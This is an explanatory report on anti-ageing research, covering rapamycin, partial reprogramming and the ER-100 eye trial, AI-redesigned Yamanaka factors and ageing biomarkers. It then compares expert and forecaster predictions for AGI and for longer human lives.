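Some single mutations double the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, Austad and colleagues estimate that mutations in a related hormone system usually extend lifespan by 20–40%. The worm can enter a dormant state when food is short, and some of the mutations that lengthen its life act through the controls for that state. Mice have no comparable state, which is one reason for the difference.

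Mammals regulate growth and hunger through hormones and organs that worms don't have. Rapamycin works in both worms and mice because it acts on cellular machinery they share. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* cites gains of 9% and 29% in two worm experiments, much the same as in mice. Acarbose acts on digestion in the mammalian gut, so a search in worms would probably have missed it. A drug that helps worms through a process found only in worms will fail in mice. Robots can now test drugs on worms so cheaply that one group has proposed trying a million treatments for under $5 million, but nobody knows what share of the successes would also work in mice.

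Evolution may explain some of the shrinkage. Animals of many species age more slowly when food is scarce, presumably so that they can breed when it returns. A year-long famine takes up much of a mouse's life but only about a hundredth of a human's, so humans would have less need for a large delay. Aubrey de Grey used this argument to predict that severe dieting, or a drug that imitates it, would add only a few years to human life.

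Restricted diets have had mixed results in monkeys. Two groups of American researchers tested them on rhesus macaques in studies that ran from 1987 to 2017. The monkeys on restricted diets lived significantly longer than the controls in one study but not in the other, where the controls weighed less to begin with. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from avoiding overeating. The studies also differed in what the animals ate and which illnesses the staff treated, so neither study establishes whether eating less slows ageing in primates.

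Rapamycin has done better so far. Lamming describes preliminary results from a trial with 66 middle-aged marmosets, small monkeys that are easier to study than macaques, in which the treated animals lived 15% longer. The researchers have not published the full data. Another trial, designed to detect a 9% change in lifespan, is giving pet dogs rapamycin or a placebo once a week. It had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and has no results yet.

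### Partial reprogramming

Rapamycin at best slows ageing. Reprogramming aims to reverse it in cells that are already old, and works as follows.

1. A skin cell and a nerve cell have the same genes but use different ones. Chemical marks on the DNA help to determine which genes are active, and the pattern of marks changes with age.
2. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to a state like that of an embryo's cells. The proteins they make, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, are now known as the Yamanaka factors. They remove many of the marks of age, but they also erase the cell's identity.
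3. Inside a body, full reprogramming would be dangerous. A nerve cell that lost its identity would stop carrying signals, and embryo-like cells can multiply into tumours.
4. In partial reprogramming, scientists switch the genes on for a limited time, hoping to restore the cell's youthful pattern before it forgets what kind of cell it is. Many leave out MYC, which can promote cancer.

In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used the other three genes, together called OSK, in mice. Ledford's *World-first* (2026) reports that damaged nerve fibres in the eye regrew, and that old mice and mice with glaucoma regained lost vision. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, whose cells do not normally regenerate in adults. 虎嗅网's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026) adds that twice as many of the nerve cells survived and five times as many fibres regenerated. These experiments measured the health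 of one organ, so they do not show that the treatment extends life.

### The first patients

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, has turned the method into a treatment called ER-100. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the eye in a single injection. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off by stopping the pills. The FDA cleared a trial of ER-100 in January 2026 (Life Biosciences, 2026), and the company had treated its first patient, who has glaucoma, by June.

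Life Biosciences presented results from three patients in October. Its *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration* reports no serious side effects after 56 days. In two of the three patients, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, so at those points the patient could detect a light less than half as bright as before. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, describes these as early signs of better vision.

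These signs are weak evidence because the trial has no placebo group, the patients know they received the treatment, and scores on such tests vary from day to day and often improve with practice. Three patients are also too few to tell us much about safety. Even if a treatment seriously harmed half the people who took it, the first three would have a one-in-eight chance of all escaping serious harm. Cancer, the main fear, could take years to appear. Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* says doctors will follow the participants for up to five years.

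The trial's safety board has recommended tripling the dose, and the study is continuing. 虎嗅网 reports a complaint that Life Biosciences began the trial without publishing peer-reviewed results from monkeys, although the company says its monkey studies went well. The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can watch it closely and a failure there is less likely to kill. Even if the trial succeeded completely, it would not show whether the cells had become younger or had only repaired themselves. The company's chief scientist, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that it is working on "one age-related disease at a time" rather than on rejuvenating the whole body.

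### Proteins that AI redesigned

AI's best-known contribution to this research is a redesign of two Yamanaka factors. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes work with Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to lengthen healthy life. With the natural factors, typically fewer than 0.1% of cells convert to stem cells, and the process can take three weeks or more. OpenAI trained a small language model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences and used it to look for better versions of SOX2 and KLF4.

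Over 30% of the new SOX2 designs in the laboratory test outperformed the natural protein, although they differed from it on average in more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. Conventional searches usually succeed less than 10% of the time and change only a few amino acids. Almost half of the new KLF4 designs also succeeded. Combining the best designs raised stem-cell marker levels more than 50-fold. More than 30% of cells from three donors over 50 showed key markers within a week.

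The 50-fold figure measures cells' progress towards becoming stem cells, so it does not mean fifty times more rejuvenation. Turning cells into stem cells is useful for growing replacement tissue in a laboratory, but partial reprogramming is meant to avoid it inside a patient.

The evidence on rejuvenation itself comes from one kind of test, in which the researchers damaged the DNA of human cells with a chemotherapy drug. They found less damage afterwards in cells with the redesigned proteins than in cells with the natural ones. They did not report whether old cells worked better while keeping their identity, or any tests in animals or people. OpenAI says the stem-cell results held across several donors, cell types and delivery methods. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

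AI has designed better tools for changing cells, but choosing drugs that lengthen life is a separate problem. Austad and colleagues point out that a model needs examples to learn from. Very few drugs reliably lengthen the lives of mice, and none is known to slow ageing in people. Experts who suggest drugs to the ITP are right less than 20% of the time, and the review finds no evidence that language models do better. The ITP could test this by accepting a batch of suggestions from the newest models, though the results would take three or four years.

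### How a marker could shorten a trial

Trials in people are slow because few participants die each year. If 70-year-olds took a drug that slowed ageing by a fifth, their yearly risk of death would rise by about 7% with each year of age instead of 8.9%. At the American death rates in the last section, about 27.3% of them would die within ten years, compared with 29.6% of untreated people. A ten-year trial would need about 6,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect, and a five-year trial would need about 61,000 in each. Even if the drug halved the speed of ageing, a ten-year trial would need about 1,100 people in each group.

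A biomarker of ageing could make such trials much smaller and shorter. In their review, Austad and colleagues compare the usual kind to an odometer, since it estimates how far a body has aged. Researchers have to measure it twice and wait in between for a difference to build up. Austad and colleagues instead propose "aging rate indicators", which would work like a speedometer and show the current pace of ageing from a single measurement.

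The table covers the same drug and assumes that both kinds of marker are perfectly trustworthy. It uses invented figures for the variation between people, two years for changes in biological age and 20% for the pace of ageing.

| What the trial measures | Length | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 years | 6,100 |
| Deaths | 5 years | 61,000 |
| Biological age (odometer) | 5 years | 63 |
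| Biological age (odometer) | 1 year | 1,570 |
| Pace of ageing (speedometer) | 1 year | 16 |

With a reliable measure of the pace of ageing, researchers could try dozens of drugs in the time that one trial now takes. AI could then learn from each round of results, which would remove much of the delay that makes ageing research hard to speed up.

### The surrogate problem

A treatment can change a marker without changing what the marker is meant to predict. Grey hair is a fair guide to age, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen anyone's life. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of death. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but a trial found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

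Amodei recognises the problem and asks for markers that are "non-Goodhart-able", meaning that they stay reliable when people deliberately try to improve their scores on them. AI makes this more important, because a powerful system searching for drugs that improve a faulty marker would be very good at finding ones that improve only the marker.

The speedometer idea has some support from studies of mice. Austad and colleagues list 12 candidate indicators, including lower mTOR activity and higher levels of certain proteins in fat and brain tissue. These indicators appear in at least ten kinds of slow-ageing mice, whether the cause is a drug, a diet or a mutation. Using them to test a drug would take about a quarter as long as a full lifespan study and cost about a twentieth as much. But most of the data come from one laboratory and one stock of mice, and researchers have yet to show that the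 indicators predict which individual mice will live longest. Exercise might also change some of the indicators without slowing ageing.

In a study that the review describes, Badenoch and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on 1,051 measurements of mouse blood, using four treatments that lengthen life, then tested it on a fifth that was left out of the training. In males, the model correctly predicted longer lives for each of the five treatments when that treatment was left out. But it also predicted longer lives for females on canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol, which do not lengthen females' lives. Austad and his co-authors take this to mean that the two sexes share some of the same changes. The result also shows that a marker can change when lifespan does not.

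Markers of ageing in people are also hard to validate, because no treatment is known to slow human ageing and could serve as a test case. Researchers can check whether a marker predicts who will die sooner, and DunedinPACE, which estimates the pace of ageing, has shown promise in clinical studies. But a marker that predicts deaths among untreated people may not indicate whether a drug prevents them. No current marker has been shown to do so for a drug against ageing, so none can yet replace a long trial.

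### Trials aimed at ageing itself

The best-known plan for such a trial is Targeting Aging with Metformin, or TAME. Its supporters have spent nearly a decade trying to start it. They persuaded the FDA to accept a combined outcome that measures whether people stay free of several common illnesses of old age. Far more people develop one of these illnesses than die in a given year, so the trial could be smaller than one that measured deaths. However, a drug could do well on this measure by preventing one or two diseases without slowing ageing generally.

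TAME has not begun because nobody has agreed to pay the roughly $50 million it would cost. Metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company would profit much if the trial succeeded. The case for the drug has also weakened. Austad and colleagues note that the ITP could not reproduce an earlier report that metformin lengthens the lives of mice, and suggest that scientists choosing today might prefer a drug such as canagliflozin. Most of the trial's difficulties come from money and incentives, and a more intelligent drug designer would not remove them.

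Almost all other human trials in this field are small and test safety or look for early signs of benefit. In one, 25 people aged 70 to 95 took rapamycin or a placebo for eight weeks, and red blood cells declined in those on the drug. Rapamycin can also weaken the immune system and raise blood sugar and blood fats. Lamming points out that experiments on laboratory mice may understate these harms, because the mice are sheltered from most infections and rarely develop clogged arteries. He attributes much of the harm to long exposure at high doses, which also disrupts a second group of proteins that contains mTOR. Weekly doses might avoid this, but they might also slow ageing less.

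### De Grey and Kaeberlein

De Grey expects much larger gains from repairing the damage of ageing than from slowing it. In his 2004 essay on escape velocity, he argued that the first treatments would not have to be very good. If they added 30% to healthy life, recipients would gain about 20 years, during which scientists could develop the next treatments.

Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing and co-founded the health company Optispan, also thinks large gains are possible. In the review he wrote with Austad and Miller, they consider a drug that would extend healthy human life by about 25%. An effect of that size is consistent with the results in mice, but they describe the evidence in humans as "essentially absent". Kaeberlein told Ledford that reprogramming has "a big upside" if it proves safe, but that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high".

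Results since 2009 give little support to de Grey's timetable. That year the ITP reported that rapamycin, started late in life, raised median lifespan in mice by 9% to 13%. Seventeen years later, with most of de Grey's 20 years gone, the ITP's best result is a 29% increase, in male mice given two drugs. Neither treatment has been proven to extend human lifespan. However, the ITP mostly tests drugs that slow ageing, while de Grey wants to repair several kinds of damage at once.

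One of his targets is senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can inflame the tissue around them. The ITP tested fisetin, a compound that supposedly removes these cells. It found no effect on lifespan and no sign that the cells had gone, so the result is stronger evidence against fisetin than against the idea of removing senescent cells.

De Grey has proposed a much harder test for repair as a whole. Researchers would take mice that normally live three years, start treating them only at age two, and keep them alive to an average age of five, which no published experiment has come close to achieving.

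## Surveys and dated forecasts

No experiment can yet give a date for superintelligence or for much longer lives, so forecasts of these dates are people's judgments of the other evidence. Their value depends partly on how accurate similar forecasts have been. Researchers have asked large numbers of AI experts for such dates since 2016. There is no comparable survey of biologists who study ageing, so the best-known dates for long life come from a few famous individuals.

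### What AI researchers expected in 2023

AI Impacts, the group that studied jumps in older technologies, also surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. This is the largest survey of AI researchers, and AI Impacts had listed no newer edition by January 2026.

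Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but respondents to the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off.

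The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, while the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines that can do every task within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

Analysts then have to combine the answers. If three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching from means to medians as high, but reports very low confidence that the switch is an improvement.

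Survey respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Just over half gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third thought it likely. In the 2022 edition, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of first matching them at every task.

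METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey about a threefold AI acceleration. The respondents were eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. A group this small can show where experts disagree, which was one of the survey's purposes, but it can't show what the field as a whole believes.

### The medians of 2050 and 2047

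In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

The definition was demanding. The system had to be on sale, so one that a company kept for its own use would not count, and running it could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Panellists had to predict when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, so someone who expected AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it existed,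 should have answered 2050.

These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' overall chance therefore reaches 50% after 2050, probably in the late 2050s.

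The panel's closest question to superintelligence was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier.

### The forecast of 2027

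The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That standard is close to superintelligence, though an AI could meet it by being only slightly better than the experts. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

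The group had expected later dates that summer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an easier milestone, when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their August medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Less than three months later, all three expected the harder milestone in 2027.

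The main reason was METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with AI supplying about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
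| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If that company is unusual or its figures are misleading, several of the estimates will be wrong at once. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would convert in the same way to a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3.

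The group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if AI's true contribution were that large, and 15% of the time if it were smaller. The report should then raise the chance of a true 1.7-fold speed-up from 4% to only 18%. Lifland and colleagues can reply that the 4% was itself too low because the model probably left something out, though they are still trying to work out what.

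*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which also gives some support for extending the trend. A probable arrival in 2027 is therefore a serious forecast, but it depends on one uncertain measurement much more than the agreement between methods suggests.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

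In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults largely the same questions about AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the responding staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could take over at least 80% of their current job by that year.

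*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees itself and did not weight their answers. Adults could answer "don't know", which 12–21% did, depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. If the same range applied to the Nobel question, the published 39% who said yes would be about 31–34% of all the adults asked. The published figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

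The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve. Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults. Staff may also know about models the public hasn't seen. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own shares benefit if investors expect it too. The survey can't separate better information from these biases.

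"Nobel-level" is also open to interpretation. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but someone who considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an equal achievement could say that AI, with a mathematician's help, reached the milestone in November 2026. Someone else might require a new drug or an experimentally confirmed physical theory. Neither kind of discovery would show that AI could do every professional's job.

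### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions explain a large part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI could replace researchers inside one company years before a product outperformed good lawyers, accountants and managers at almost all their desk work. The milestone with the earlier date could even be the harder one, and someone could believe both forecasts, if regulation or high running costs delayed the product. But definitions alone can't explain why the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the institute's median expert gave only about a 20% chance that the institute's own milestone would be reached by 2039.

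The date of a survey also matters. The institute's survey closed in May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. Forecasts can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer. But even before the proofs and METR's report, the AI Futures Project expected much faster progress than the institute's panel did.

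People's forecasts also differ for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the spread in the institute's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't mean that experts agree on that year, or that the typical expert feels sure of it.

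### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The institute reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that result in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

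Forecasts of research mathematics did no better. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, came three years later. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year, so a success in 2026 was surprising but not impossible.

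In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was already close to both medians.

Other forecasts have been accurate or have predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Many of those forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others had published in April 2025. They found that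 measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

This record is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the institute's panel did, but we can't tell from it how much earlier. A benchmark measures one set of well-defined tasks, whereas the AGI that the panel forecast has to do well in every non-physical occupation. None of the models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees on any task, despite their excellent benchmark scores.

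Accuracy doesn't even carry over reliably between questions about AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

### Dates for longer lives

Kurzweil gave the boldest date in a lecture at MIT in October 2025, when he said that people would reach escape velocity by about 2032, starting with those who take the most care of their health. He would be 84 that year, so he has a strong personal reason to hope he is right. The forecast is hard to test because it starts with careful people. If everyone reached escape velocity, death rates would be falling by about 8% a year, which national statistics would show within a few years. But healthy habits and wealth could explain low death rates in a small group.

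At Davos in January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI might double lifespans in "five to 10 years", but the date depends on when sufficiently powerful AI arrives. His range would end in 2037 if that AI arrived at the end of 2027, and in 2060 if it arrived in 2050. Among people who accept his estimate of how fast biology could advance, most of the disagreement over the date would be about when that AI will arrive. Few of the people in these surveys were experts on the speed of biological progress.

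Hassabis made a more modest claim about medicine on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, saying that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. This would lead to very long lives only if "all disease" included ageing itself, since curing cancer and heart disease together would add only about six years. Amodei and Hassabis both run companies whose value rises with such hopes, but they also know far more than most people about what AI can do.

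No good survey shows when ageing researchers expect life expectancy to reach 120 or 150, or whether they expect escape velocity at all. The geneticist Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues asked experts on ageing more basic questions for a 2024 paper, *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging*, and found no majority view on what ageing is, what causes it or when it begins. Until experts agree on what counts as rejuvenation, a median date for it would be hard to interpret.

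In 2000 Steven Austad, who co-wrote the review of anti-ageing drugs, bet fellow researcher S. Jay Olshansky that someone already alive would live to 150. The result is due in 2150. Austad is among the optimists in his field, but he would win if a single person lived that long, even if average lifespans stayed below 100.

### Why skill at one kind of forecast may not transfer

Kurzweil's medical forecasts have done much worse than his AI forecasts. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029. That seemed extreme then, but the AI Futures Project now expects it sooner. The cures he expected in the 2010s did not arrive, nor did the rejuvenation he said in 2009 would be possible by 2024. He now hopes for these advances in the 2030s.

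He relies on exponential trends for both subjects because he thinks medicine is becoming an information technology. In computing, engineers can measure the improvement every year, and a forecaster can extend the line. The price of DNA sequencing has followed a similar curve, but no curve connects cheaper sequencing to years of life. Treatments also have to pass slow trials, which most drugs fail.

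Forecasters of AI benchmarks learn within months whether they were wrong and can adjust, while someone who predicts a doubled lifespan may wait decades to find out. AI benchmark forecasts have also tended to underestimate the speed of progress, whereas enthusiasts have tended to set dates for rejuvenation too early. Experts' underestimates of AI therefore don't imply that they are underestimating longevity by a similar amount. But the sceptics' record isn't good either, since life expectancy has passed many of the limits proposed for it.

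Researchers could start building a better record by asking about events only a few years away. Biologists who study ageing could predict whether rapamycin will lengthen the lives of pet dogs in the current trial, whether any drug will beat the best result in the mouse testing programme by 2030, and whether a biomarker will correctly identify the drugs that work. Comparing their predictions with the results would show whose judgment on ageing deserves the most weight, though it wouldn't give a date for escape velocity.
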